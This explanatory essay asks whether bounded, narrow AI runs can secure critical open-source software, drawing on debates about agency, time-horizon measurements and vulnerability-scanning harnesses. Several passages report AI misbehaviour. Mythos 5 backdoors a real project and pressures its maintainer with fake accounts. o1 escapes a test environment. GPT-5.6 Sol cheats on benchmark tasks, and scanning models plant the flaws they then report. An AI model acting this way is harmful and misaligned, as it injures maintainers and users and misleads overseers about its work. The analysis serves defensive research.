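# Whether short-horizon, narrow AI systems are enough for large defensive tasks such as securing critical software

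## What the question means and the positions on it

Banks, hospitals and power companies depend on open-source software, whose code anyone may read, copy and reuse. A shared component, such as a library that encrypts network traffic or unpacks compressed files, can be part of thousands of products, and a flaw in it can expose all of them. Volunteers or very small teams maintain many such libraries. Finding and fixing the flaws in all the open-source code that essential services run on is an enormous defensive project, although most of the tasks within it are small.

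AI systems can already do many of those jobs. The dispute is about what kind of system could complete the whole project. On one view, a very large number of short, separate AI tasks will be enough, provided that people and ordinary programs organise them well. On the other, the project needs AI agents that pursue the goal itself for days or months. The answer affects how much autonomy people would have to give AI systems to defend them well. It also matters for other defensive projects, such as proving programs correct and watching for new pathogens.

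### Three meanings of a long horizon

People who call the securing of this code a "long-horizon" task may have any of three things in mind.

Task length is the time a skilled person would need for a task. An experienced programmer might repair a simple flaw in an afternoon but need a year to rewrite a large library in a safer language. The repair still counts as an afternoon's task even if an AI system finishes it in a few minutes.

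Run length is how long an AI system works before something checks its output or someone stops it. Many ten-minute runs, each ending in a test, can add up to a large amount of work.

A system has long-horizon agency when it pursues one goal over a long time, choosing and revising the steps itself. A hospital might tell an agent to keep its software secure for a year and let the agent decide what to inspect, whom to contact and what to do when someone refuses a repair.

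A project can be long even if each AI run is short and no AI system holds the long-term goal. Suppose a program starts a fresh AI scan of every changed file each night for ten years. The people who set up the scans hold the ten-year goal, and no run carries a plan over to the next night. Securing the world's critical code would take human experts an immense amount of time, so the total task length is great, but it doesn't follow that any single run must be long or that any AI system must hold the goal.

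A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use, and a patch is a code change meant to remove it. Many vulnerabilities are mistakes in handling memory, where the program reads or writes beyond the space set aside for a piece of data, and an attacker who controls the input can exploit this. Fuzzing is an established way to find such flaws. A tool runs the program on very many generated inputs and records which ones make it fail. An input that demonstrates a flaw, for example by crashing the program, is called a proof of vulnerability. In an open-source project, a maintainer controls what goes into the code and decides whether to accept a patch.

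A bounded subtask is a piece of work with fixed inputs, a fixed form of output, a time limit and a test of success. For example, an AI system might receive one source file and an input that crashes the program, and have twenty minutes to return a patch that stops the crash and still passes the project's tests. The checker is whatever accepts or rejects the result, such as a test suite, a program that verifies mathematical proofs or a human reviewer. The harness is the ordinary program that divides the work, calls the models and tools, and collects the results. If people set the steps and their order in advance, the harness is a fixed workflow. A general coding agent, by contrast, is a model with broad tools that decides what to read, change and test.

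A narrow system is built for a single kind of task or restricted to one. The model inside it may be general. For example, a leading language model that can discuss chemistry and French law is part of a narrow system if its harness only lets it propose patches.

### Four questions for each step

Securing a software library involves many different steps, and bounded work may be enough for some of them but not others. Four questions help to tell which.

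One question is whether the work can be divided in advance. Searching for flaws often divides well, because a harness can give each run a single file or function. A flaw that arises only when two distant components interact is harder to catch this way, because nobody knows beforehand which two components to include in the same run.

The answer depends partly on how easily each piece of the work can be checked. A crash shows within seconds that a program has a flaw. A patch is harder to judge because it must remove the flaw and preserve everything else that users rely on, including behaviour that no test covers. In *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* (2026), Bruce Schneier doubted that AI systems would patch vulnerabilities as easily as they find them, since patching often takes broader testing and a fuller understanding of the software. The ease of checking also determines how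 far small error rates build up over a long task.

Someone or something has to coordinate the project by deciding which programs matter most, noticing when many reports describe the same flaw, and stopping one patch from undoing another. Conventional software can do part of this, and people can do part. The project requires long-horizon agency only if some of the coordination is left for an AI agent because neither can do it.

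One question is whether the result is fast and cheap enough. The standard depends on how quickly attackers act, since even a correct patch is too late if it arrives after the attack. Schneier points out that customers install updates late, and large organisations later still, because an untested update could break the systems they depend on. Some older devices have no security team supporting them, and some cannot be patched at all. Faster AI does little to reduce these delays, or the resulting backlog of unpatched vulnerabilities, unless it also speeds up testing and installation.

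### The case that bounded work adds up

The most developed argument that narrow systems are enough predates today's language models. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Drexler (2019) proposed thinking of advanced AI as "comprehensive AI services", a growing collection of systems that each perform some task for a user or another system. He objected to the habit of picturing it as a single mind pursuing its own ends.

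Drexler starts from software engineering, where developers routinely build complex services out of specialised ones, including some that coordinate the rest. He then assumes that advances in AI will let people automate human tasks piece by piece, including the tasks that make up AI research and development. One of the resulting services develops new services when no existing system can do a job. Together, the services can then approach general intelligence even though none of them pursues an open-ended goal. People can still develop agents, as one product among others.

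Drexler uses translation to show that a system can know a great deal and still do only one thing. A translation system improves with knowledge of history, psychology and engineering, and people could train it on ever larger bodies of text. But each job is to turn one text into another, and a plan about the future of the world would not help with that. The same reasoning applies to a patch-writing system that contains a general model.

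Drexler bases his argument about large projects on how people already work. People divide knowledge and labour in all complex tasks, and the abilities that exceed any single human's belong to organisations. He argues that high-level engineering design breaks down into distinct subtasks that do not require an agent, even though it seems to need a far-sighted planner. Similarly, no single employee does all the work of securing a bank.

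The comparison with organisations has a weakness, because employees are themselves agents with long horizons. Without being asked, they notice when an instruction has stopped making sense and repair gaps in the plan that their managers never see. A harness that hands out bounded subtasks loses this judgement unless something replaces it. Drexler proposes coordinating services and human oversight, which he thinks adds value rather than just slowing the work. In 2019 he also expected that people would be needed for some time to make fundamental innovations and decide where to search for them. He left open when a collection of services might begin to behave like an agent. His argument makes the design plausible, but it cannot show that people and programs could manage the coordinating work in any particular project.

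He also does not deny that agents will exist or that they could be dangerous. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes his later disclaimer that the importance of worries about agents is "assumed, not debated".

Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt make a more practical case in Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025). They list AI applications that could reduce the risk of catastrophe, including tools that greatly improve information security and systems that screen for or detect pandemic pathogens. They advise people who want to automate such work to pick recurring, self-contained tasks that have clear inputs and outputs and that available systems can handle. These criteria are close to the definition of a bounded subtask. They add that people can create more such tasks by redesigning their procedures, for instance with standard templates, better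 documentation and collections of good past work.

Two further points in Forethought's argument apply directly to software. First, gaining a few months can matter a great deal if it brings a protective capability into use before the dangerous capability it counters. Second, cheap AI reasoning makes some very laborious strategies feasible. For example, most projects once had no practical way to read every line of a widely used library and reread it all after each change, but now they can if they can pay for it.

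Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt do not claim that self-contained tools are enough. Their list also includes automating AI safety research, much of which would be hard to divide into pieces with clear inputs and outputs. They also expect the main obstacle to adopting some applications to lie outside AI. Their case supports starting with bounded work, but it gives a sceptic no reason to think that such work can complete the larger task.

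### The case for agents

Opposition to the sufficiency view goes back to a debate about "tool AI". Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed in 2011 that advanced AI could work like Google Maps, calculating and displaying the best action and leaving a person to decide whether to take it. An agent would make the same calculation and then act. Gwern replies in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that people will prefer agents for two reasons, one economic and one concerning intelligence.

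The economic argument rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If one step takes up a fraction *f* of the total time, speeding up all the other steps can make the whole process at most 1/*f* times as fast. In Gwern's example, a human overseer accounts for half the delay in a trading system's decisions, so even an infinitely fast algorithm could only double the system's speed. Similarly, if a maintainer's review takes a tenth of the time needed to produce a patch, speeding up the other steps could make the process at most ten times as fast. Gwern also argues that oversight gets worse as machines improve, because people lose the skill to correct them and begin to approve whatever they produce. In chess matches between teams of humans and computers, the human partner eventually lost games by making mistakes that the opposing program could exploit.

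Gwern's economic argument is about people in the loop, but bounded work doesn't need a person at every step. For example, a test suite can reject a bad patch in seconds. An agent also faces the same maintainer and hospital update schedule as a fixed workflow, unless someone gives it the power to bypass them. Gwern's point is therefore strong only for steps where no automatic check can replace human judgement.

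The second argument is that freedom to act makes a system better at thinking, because a system that chooses what to look at next, how long to compute and which experiment to run will learn more from the same resources. Gwern compares this to statistics, where a trial that may stop as soon as the result is clear often needs only a fraction of the subjects of a fixed design. The best agent must also be at least as good as the best tool, because an agent can always decline to act and then does just what a tool does. Gwern adds that this holds only if the agent has enough data to learn when acting does not help. In security, the argument favours a system that can follow a suspicion from file to file over one that must judge a single file chosen by a harness.

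That seems right, but the proof concerns which system is best, and a defender only needs one that is good enough. A narrow system might find fewer flaws per hour than an agent and still find the important ones before attackers do. However, attackers can use agents too, and every improvement in those agents raises the standard that defenders must meet. Much of the advantage Gwern describes is also available on a small scale. For example, a harness can let a model choose which files to open for twenty minutes and then stop it. The model can then follow a lead without having a goal that lasts beyond the run.

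*Tools want to become agents* argues that a tool AI asked for the best plan to reach a goal with the resources at hand may well recommend running itself as an agent, because it is the most effective of those resources. A subtask that accepts only a patch as output leaves no room for such a recommendation, but the problem returns if an AI system also draws up the plan that the subtasks come from.

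In *Ability to Solve Long-Horizon Tasks Correlates With Wanting Things* (2023), Nate Soares, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, draws a closer link between long tasks and goals. His examples are novel large-scale engineering projects and long fiction series with much foreshadowing. AI systems of the time were poor at such tasks and also showed little behaviour that looked like wanting anything. Soares claims that these were more or less the same fact. In his sense, a system wants an outcome if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles, whatever goes on inside it.

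Soares argues that a long task in a complicated world brings surprises that no plan could list beforehand, so success takes skill at getting past each obstacle and turning back towards the target. A system with that skill meets the definition of wanting. Soares treats this as a matter of degree and allows that a chess program already has a little of it, because it steers towards checkmate whatever its opponent does. If securing the world's software is such a task, then whatever secures it will have the persistence that makes powerful AI worrying.

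The weak point is the phrase "whatever secures it". Something must keep returning to the goal, but that something can be an organisation of people, programs and short AI runs. A company can pursue profit through decades of surprises while many of its staff attend only to the day's work. In the same way, a security team can hold the goal, look at the results each week and change the instructions for the next batch of runs, none of which is trying to preserve last week's plan. This works best when surprises come between steps, where people or a harness can deal with them. If a surprise comes in the middle of a step that nobody can usefully interrupt, such as a redesign in which each choice depends on all the earlier ones, the system doing that step needs some of the persistence Soares describes.

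Experiments on the skills behind long tasks have been suggestive at best. *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2025) started from the hypothesis that persistence, dexterity and adaptability underlie success on such tasks, and tested models on simple generated exercises aimed at each skill. Scores on one adaptability exercise had a correlation of 0.95 with scores on SWE-bench, a benchmark of repairs to real open-source programs. This result is preliminary, and because newer models tend to be better at most things, the correlation cannot show that adaptability causes the success. SWE-bench problems are also fairly self-contained and come with tests, so adapting during one of these repairs is different from adapting while pursuing a goal for months.

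In the later *Aren't AIs just tools?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training AI systems to be more effective tends to make them more driven and more like agents, and that companies push in that direction because customers want it. They cite OpenAI's o1 model, which got out of its test environment to fix a broken test. If they are right, giving a general model a narrow task does not make the model narrow. The harness then has to limit the model by withholding files, network connections and permissions, since an instruction to stay on task may not be enough.

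### Secure software and a secure world

The strongest claim against narrow systems concerns a different task. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the institute where Soares works, argued in "AGI Ruin" (2022) that no weak AI can carry out a decisive protective act. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with abilities as broad as a human's. According to the *Summary of “AGI Ruin”*, Yudkowsky uses "pivotal act" for a difficult action that greatly reduces the risk to humanity's existence, such as preventing anyone else from building a dangerous AGI. A "weak pivotal act" would achieve this with an AI too limited to be dangerous itself.

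Yudkowsky holds that no such act exists. He argues that an AI weak enough to be safe could not stop every other developer in the world, because doing so takes a great deal of power and an AI that can exercise that much power is dangerous.

Repairing the code that banks run on is not a pivotal act in this sense. A reader could accept all of Yudkowsky's reasoning and still expect narrow systems to secure every bank in the world. His reasoning concerns whether secure software would be enough to prevent catastrophe. The best reply, from Drexler, rejects the idea that safety must come from one decisive act. Drexler expects highly capable services to exist before comparably capable independent agents do. People could use those services to prepare defences while nothing opposes them, and strong defences could then constrain an agent with bad aims. He concedes that his brief analysis raises more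 questions than it explores. The two disagree about whether defences that many people build up over years can hold against an attacker far more capable than any they have faced.

Software could at most be one part of such defences. Schneier imagines a future in which code has essentially no vulnerabilities left, and expects attackers to move elsewhere. They would deceive users, steal passwords, look for loopholes in what a system legitimately permits, and try to manipulate the defenders' own AI. Better information security still has some bearing on catastrophe. In Forethought's account, it could limit the spread of powerful models, make it easier for their developers to agree not to race, and reduce the chance that a rogue model copies itself out of a company's computers. Those effects would be valuable even if they fell well short of what Yudkowsky thinks necessary. Evidence about patches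 can show whether narrow systems can secure software, but we can infer very little from it about whether the world would then be safe.

### What depends on the answer

If short-horizon, narrow systems are enough, society can carry out large defensive tasks without relying on agents with wide latitude. An agent responsible for a hospital's software would need accounts, passwords, network access and perhaps the authority to change running systems, and those permissions would also let it do great damage. A system that is given one file and returns one patch can do harm mainly through the patch. A harmful patch might pass every test, but a checker can examine it before it is applied.

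In a July 2026 test, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. No real-world harm followed. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which analysed the test late in 2026, says in its *Incident Report* (2026) that the model was running under "deliberately permissive conditions". The attempt lasted 34 hours, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026). *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that in simulated replications the model frequently attacked even where it stated, when asked directly, that doing so would harm real people.

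If some steps turn out to need an agent, defenders will have to weigh the harm from unfixed flaws against the risk of giving an agent access. They can decide this separately for each step. For example, an agent might investigate a flaw for hours inside an isolated copy of a program, while a fixed workflow and a maintainer control everything that leaves the copy.

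## When a long task can be split into short, checked steps

A large project takes many steps, so even a small chance of failure at each one makes it unlikely that a single long run will get everything right. Splitting the work helps only if checks catch the failures, and those checks have to be strict.

### How failures add up

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord of the University of Oxford proposed a simple model of failure on long tasks. He used data from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems on tasks that it has also timed skilled people doing. In his model, an agent runs the same risk of failure in every minute of a task, counted in the time a person would need. Its chance of success is then

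S = 2^(−t/h)

where *t* is the length of the task and *h* is the length at which the agent succeeds half the time. METR calls *h* the 50% time horizon. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with an even chance of getting through Monday's work has only a one-in-four chance of getting through both Monday's and Tuesday's.

If a project would take a skilled person 40 hours and the agent's horizon is 4 hours, one run succeeds with probability 2^(−10), or about 0.1%. Splitting the project into 40 one-hour pieces does not by itself improve those odds. Each piece succeeds with probability 2^(−1/4), or 84%, so the chance that all 40 succeed at the first attempt is still 0.1%.

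Checking makes the difference. If a perfect checker rejects every bad piece and the harness keeps trying until a piece passes, each piece needs 1/0.84 = 1.19 attempts on average. The whole project then takes about 48 hours of work, measured in human time. (An AI system usually works several times faster than that.)

Real checkers make mistakes. Suppose this one wrongly accepts 5% of bad pieces. Then 84.1% of attempts produce a good piece and 0.8% produce a bad piece that the checker accepts, so about 0.94% of accepted pieces are bad. The chance that at least one of the 40 accepted pieces contains a hidden error is 1 − 0.9906^40, or about 31%.

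The same calculation for pieces of other lengths, with the horizon still at 4 hours, gives these results:

| Length of each piece | Success per attempt | Expected work with a perfect checker | Chance of a hidden error if 5% of bad pieces pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 hours | 0.1% | about 41,000 hours | 98% |
| 8 hours | 25% | 160 hours | 50% |
| 4 hours | 50% | 80 hours | 39% |
| 1 hour | 84% | 48 hours | 31% |
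| 10 minutes | 97% | 41 hours | 30% |

Most of the benefit comes from making the pieces shorter than the model's horizon. Splitting them further helps little, and it can never bring the risk of a hidden error below about 29%, because each extra piece is another chance for the checker to miss an error. A stricter checker that accepts only 1% of bad one-hour pieces helps much more, reducing the risk to about 7%. A better model with a 40-hour horizon reduces it to about 3%, even with the original checker.

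Checks also take effort, which limits how short the pieces can usefully be. If each check takes as much effort as 15 minutes of work, pieces of about an hour require the least total effort in this example. With a one-minute check, the best length is about 18 minutes.

In the calculation, any hidden error counts as a failure of the whole task. That is right for a program whose parts all depend on one another, but too strict for 40 repairs to 40 separate libraries, where one bad patch leaves the other 39 useful.

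### When trying again does not help

In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord dropped his assumption of constant risk and accepted a newer analysis that fitted METR's data with one more parameter. The new model predicts that agents do better on tasks longer than their horizon, and worse on shorter ones, than his first model did. With the typical value of the new parameter, a single run of the 40-hour project succeeds about 6% of the time, and a one-hour piece succeeds 74% of the time instead of 84%. A perfect checker still brings the total down to about 54 hours. Without a checker, all 40 pieces would succeed at the first attempt only about six times in a million, far less often than one long run.

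That last result depends on why the curve has this shape. If an agent becomes more reliable as it gets to know the problem, every fresh start loses that gain. But the curve may have this shape simply because the tasks differ in difficulty. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that these explanations cannot be distinguished using METR's success curves, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with a constant risk of failure, can produce the same curve.

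Repeated runs of the same task are more informative. Zhao found no evidence in METR's repeated runs that the risk of failure falls during a task. For the five leading models in an older dataset, the results suggested that the risk rises, although this depends on assumptions that cannot be checked against the data. Difficulty may also grow faster than the time people need to complete a task. So there is only weak evidence that starting afresh is a major disadvantage.

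A more practical problem is that some pieces are harder than others. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying helps only with the mixed cases. In the worked example, the 84% might mean that the agent always solves 84% of the pieces and never solves the others, which would leave about six of the 40 unfinished however often the harness retried.

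If an agent cannot solve a piece and keeps submitting bad answers, a checker that wrongly accepts 5% of them will pass one after 20 attempts on average. With unlimited retries, the piece will eventually be marked as solved when it isn't. The harness therefore needs to limit attempts and send pieces that reach the limit elsewhere, such as to a person or a stronger model.

Shorter pieces are not always much easier for AI systems. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) re-estimated how the difficulty of 228 METR tasks for AI systems rises with the time humans need to complete them, and found that it was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. If that holds for the pieces of a project, an AI system would do each piece hardly more reliably after a half-hour piece was cut into fifteen two-minute ones, and the checker would have fifteen results to judge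 instead of one.

### Errors that breed errors

A model's earlier output can also cause errors later in a long run. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* with a task that needs no planning. They gave each model a list of five-letter words, each paired with a number, and asked it to keep a running total of the numbers as they named words one at a time. Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time, but even the best model in this experiment, which had to answer without reasoning first, fell below a 50% chance of an error-free run within 15 turns.

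The researchers then rewrote the record of earlier turns so that it contained a chosen share of wrong totals. The more errors the record contained, the more often the model was wrong at turn 100. Making the models larger did not fix this. Models trained to reason before answering were unaffected, and removing the earlier turns from the record helped the others. A harness that starts each piece of the task with a clean record does this automatically.

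Reasoning also let models carry out far more steps in one go. GPT-5 completed 2,176 additions with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for the next best model, Claude 4 Sonnet. Every model received the plan along with the task, so these figures measure how well a model carries out instructions and are only weak evidence of whether it could have worked out the steps itself.

### A million steps without an error

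Some steps have no test that can reject a bad answer. For these, the harness can ask a model the same question several times and compare the answers. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) built a system called MAKER that does this, described in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. It gives each step to a separate model call and accepts an answer once it has *k* more votes than any other.

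Suppose that each vote is right with probability *p* and that all the wrong votes go to the same wrong answer, which is the worst case. The lead then moves up or down by one with each vote, and the voting stops when it reaches *k* in either direction. This is a classic problem about a gambler who plays until winning or losing a fixed sum. Its solution gives the chance that the right answer wins:

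1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

With *p* = 0.99, taking a single vote per step would almost certainly lead to at least one error in a million-step task. Requiring a lead of three votes gives about a 36% chance of getting every step right, and requiring a lead of four gives about 99%. Each extra vote in the required lead makes an error at a given step about 99 times rarer, so a task a thousand times as long needs a lead only one or two votes larger.

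Meyerson and colleagues tried this on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. Each call to the model included the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and returned one move and the new position. The system discarded answers that were very long or badly formatted, because both were signs of faulty reasoning. Using a small, cheap model and requiring a lead of three votes to accept an answer, it completed the puzzle without error.

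Sinha and colleagues, by contrast, found that majority voting barely increased the number of steps a model could complete, but they were voting on totals that each took many steps to reach. In Meyerson's analysis, the cost of voting rises exponentially with the number of steps between votes, because long chains of decisions rarely agree. With 99% accuracy per step, voting once every thousand steps costs over ten thousand times as much as voting at every step, for the same 90% chance of overall success.

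The result also depends on errors being roughly independent. If a model is more likely to give a particular wrong answer than the right one, extra votes make that wrong answer more likely to win. At *p* = 0.4, the right answer wins 23% of the time with a lead of three votes and less than 2% of the time with a lead of ten. One such step in a million would make the puzzle's solution wrong. Meyerson and colleagues saw some clustering of errors, and one step took 18 rounds of voting. Discarding suspicious answers reduced the clustering, and they suggest rewording the question between votes to reduce it further.

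Voting would be harder to use for software repair, because two correct patches can look completely different and the harness would need a reliable way to recognise that they do the same thing. The puzzle also comes with a known strategy and list of moves, whereas a programmer who starts to investigate a flaw may not know whether the repair will need three changes or thirty. Without a list of steps, the harness can't divide the work among separate calls.

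### How long a task AI systems can now complete

AI systems have improved so quickly that four hours is already far too low an estimate of their horizon for some work. METR publishes regular measurements, most recently in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

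If "can finish" means success half the time, the 40-hour project in the example now has a 50% chance of succeeding in one run. Defensive work often needs a much higher success rate. On Ord's first model, an agent with a 40-hour horizon reaches 99% only on tasks of about 35 minutes. That figure is very uncertain, since Ord later noted that two curves that fit the data about equally well give task lengths for 99% success that differ by a factor of twenty. The 80% level is easier to measure. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), which introduced these measurements, found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

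The exact horizons are less certain than the trend. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler allowed for uncertainty in how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but plausible systematic errors in those times could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

Cheating can greatly change how long a task a model appears able to complete. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* describes METR's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, in which the model cheated on some tasks. Its measured time horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR considered neither figure robust. A harness that cannot detect cheating would accept the cheated work as successful.

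METR's tasks are also cleaner than most real work. They are self-contained, need no knowledge of earlier conversations and have success criteria that a program can score. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers tasks that the company's own researchers gave to agents. Without help, the agents completed an estimated 46% of those that would take a person two to four hours. The success rate on METR's tasks is about the same for tasks many times longer. The two sets of tasks differ in many ways, but this gap fits METR's warning that AI systems do worse on messier work.

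OpenAI's agents also did much better at some kinds of work than at others. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software*, reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for the systems that run finished models. Fortune (2026) reported in September that people had also intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that took the agents four to eight hours.

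In a large defensive project, how long each piece of work should be depends heavily on the kind of work. A harness designer who assumed a week-long horizon from METR's headline figure could badly overestimate how much of a messy repair to hand to an AI system at once.

### What makes a task divisible

Splitting a long task into short, checked steps works only if the pieces have small interfaces, meaning that whoever does one piece needs to know little about the others. In the Towers of Hanoi, the position of the disks and the last move are enough to choose the next move. In software, two patches can each be correct alone and still conflict. Forty pieces form 780 pairs, and if each pair has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of conflict, there is a 54% chance of at least one conflict. Checking each piece separately will miss these conflicts. Small interfaces reduce the number of combinations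 to test because fewer pieces can affect each other.

Splitting a task also requires that an error in one piece not spread to others. The estimate of 48 hours assumes that redoing a failed piece takes one more hour. If pieces 6 through 40 all build on piece 5, and a mistake in piece 5 is found only at piece 40, the harness has to redo 36 pieces. Independent repairs to separate libraries avoid this problem, but redesigning how a program manages its memory doesn't, because later code depends on the early choices.

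The checker must be fast enough to use on every attempt and strict enough to keep hidden errors rare. These demands often conflict. A test suite is fast but can accept a wrong patch, while a careful reviewer is stricter but may take longer than the repair did. Formal proofs come closest to meeting both demands, provided that people have specified the right thing to prove, because a small program can check every step. Kwa and colleagues noticed that agents struggled where they had no clear feedback, so a good checker may also help an agent during a run.

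Finally, someone must know how to divide the task before the work starts. This is where the puzzle differs most from a real project.

### Who does the dividing

Before today's agents existed, the research nonprofit Ought studied factored cognition, which asks whether a group can solve a hard problem when each member sees only a small part of it. In an experiment reported in 2020, Ought prepared short arguments for true and false claims about film reviews. Each participant saw one step of an argument, without the review or the other steps, and judged whether it was sound. This exposed some of the false claims, but participants disagreed so often that Ought considered the method brittle even for arguments with only a few steps. Participants had this trouble even though they only had to check the steps, which were written by people who knew the whole review.

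A serious objection to bounded work is that the person or system that divides a project may have to understand all of it, follow its progress for months and revise the plan when something fails. Dividing the project would then be the long-horizon task, and the short runs would do only the easy part.

The objection is too strong for much of software security. Without understanding the code, a program can list every function in a library, every file that changed overnight or every input that caused a crash, and it can update the list automatically. In explaining its own measurements, METR similarly treats a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, rather than as a 1,000-hour task.

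Dividing some tasks takes expert judgement, but people can often reuse the division. Suppose an engineer needs five hours to divide a 40-hour repair into good pieces. By Amdahl's law, automating everything else could make that project at most eight times as fast. But if the same division works for a thousand similar libraries, the five hours become negligible for each one. This is a strong reason to begin with kinds of flaw that recur across many programs.

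An AI system can also propose how to divide the task, as a bounded subtask. Meyerson and colleagues tried this in a small experiment in which some model calls split a problem in two and others voted on the proposed splits. They report promising results on multiplying large numbers. Multiplication is a favourable case because standard methods already exist for splitting it up and recombining the parts exactly. A plan for making a large program safer has no such guarantee, so every piece could pass its tests while the main weakness remains because the plan omitted it.

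Recent results give some reason for caution about letting AI make such plans. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a test in which METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems. METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Designing an evaluation differs from dividing a repair into steps, but both require judgement about what matters, which no quick automatic test can confirm.

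The objection is strongest when the right way to divide the task changes as the work proceeds. METR's example of a true multi-hour task is debugging a complex system in which each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already failed. A harness can handle part of this by keeping a written record. After each batch, a fresh run reads the record and proposes the next few pieces, so no run has to last long. The record must list the failed attempts and the reasons they failed, or the next run will repeat them. If much of that understanding is hard to write down, a single agent that works on the problem throughout has an advantage, and so does an engineer who follows the work from one batch to the next.

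## Finding vulnerabilities piece by piece

Searching for vulnerabilities is one of the easiest parts of the defensive project to divide, because source code already comes in files and functions. In May 2026, Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* described a scanning harness codenamed MDASH that the company's engineers use on Windows. Several of its builders came from the team that won a US government competition for automatic bug-finding. MDASH works in five stages: preparing the code, scanning it, validating the findings, removing duplicates and proving that the remaining flaws are real. Anthropic and the internet company Cloudflare have publicly described similar harnesses.

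### The steps of a scan

MDASH first indexes the code so that later runs can look up related functions quickly. It also analyses past changes to draw up a threat model, an account of where an attacker could reach the program and what harm could follow. Source code doesn't contain everything a threat model needs. In *Using LLMs to Secure Source Code*, Yan (2026) points out that an LLM reading the program cannot recover an unwritten design decision or know that a firewall protects a service. Yan works at Anthropic and has helped security teams use its Claude models. He advises them to have the model interview the engineers who know the system and write down the answers so that later scans of the same code can reuse them.

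The harness then decides which files to check first. In Anthropic's harness, described in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), Claude scores every file from 1 to 5. A file that only defines constants gets a 1, while one that interprets raw data from the internet gets a 5. The harness checks the highest-scoring files first, so a mistaken score can leave a flawed file unread if the money runs out.

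Each file then goes to a separate copy of the model, which runs in a container that has the program and its source code but no internet access. The model gets a one-paragraph prompt to find a vulnerability. It reads the code, identifies a possible flaw, runs the program to check, and repeats this as needed. It then either reports that it found nothing or submits a bug report with an input that demonstrates the flaw. People decided how to divide the work, but the model works on its own piece like a general coding agent.

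MDASH also divides the search by type of flaw. It has more than 100 specialised "agents", each a model with its own instructions, tools and rule for when to stop. Microsoft built them by studying past vulnerabilities and their patches. In Microsoft's *From research to reality*, Taesoo Kim, who leads the work, says that a model asked to look for everything at once gets distracted, and its reasoning can lead it to dismiss a real flaw. An unspecialised model runs alongside the specialised agents and catches more than half of the bugs, though most of those are shallow.

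Cloudflare first tried the opposite design, giving a general coding agent a whole repository. Cloudflare reports that the agent produced findings but covered little of the code, because such agents pursue one hypothesis at a time. In *Build your own vulnerability harness*, Jones, Godoi and Bourzikas add that a long session fills the model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, and the model then loses track of flaws it found earlier. Cloudflare's replacement keeps each run below a quarter of the window and stores every result in a database. Gwern considered the freedom to choose what to look at next an advantage of agents. Cloudflare's experience suggests that a harness is better at ensuring that all the code gets examined, although this is one company's account and not a controlled comparison.

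Most first findings need to be checked. In MDASH, further model runs argue for and against each one. Kim's team based one of these roles on a software developer who insists that the behaviour is intended, and another on a security researcher who thinks it needs fixing. If they disagree, MDASH marks the finding as less certain and later stages put more effort into it. Anthropic's harness gives the report to a fresh run and asks whether the bug is real and interesting. Cloudflare uses different models for searching and checking, which should make it less likely that both make the same mistake. Yan recommends hiding the searcher's reasoning from the checker. He also warns against making the searcher debate its own findings, because it then starts to leave out uncertain findings that might have proved right.

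Independent runs often report the same flaw. Cloudflare's system held 13,841 findings in June 2026, or about 96 million pairs, which is far too many for a model to compare. Ordinary code therefore picks out findings that share files, functions or rare words, and a model decides whether a single repair would fix several of them. Jones and colleagues report that this removed 5,442 duplicates. No person or model had to review all the findings at once, so at least this part of the coordination doesn't need a long-horizon agent.

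The last step is to run the program. AddressSanitizer, an excellent checker for memory errors, watches a running program and reports when it touches memory it shouldn't. Anthropic sent Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, 112 bugs found by an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, and according to Carlini and colleagues, all of them were real.

Even this check has gaps. Cloudflare's models sometimes edited the source code to create a flaw and then reported it, so the harness now runs every demonstration against an untouched copy. A crash also doesn't show how serious a bug is. By Anthropic's account of the work with Mozilla, the 112 reports included 22 vulnerabilities.

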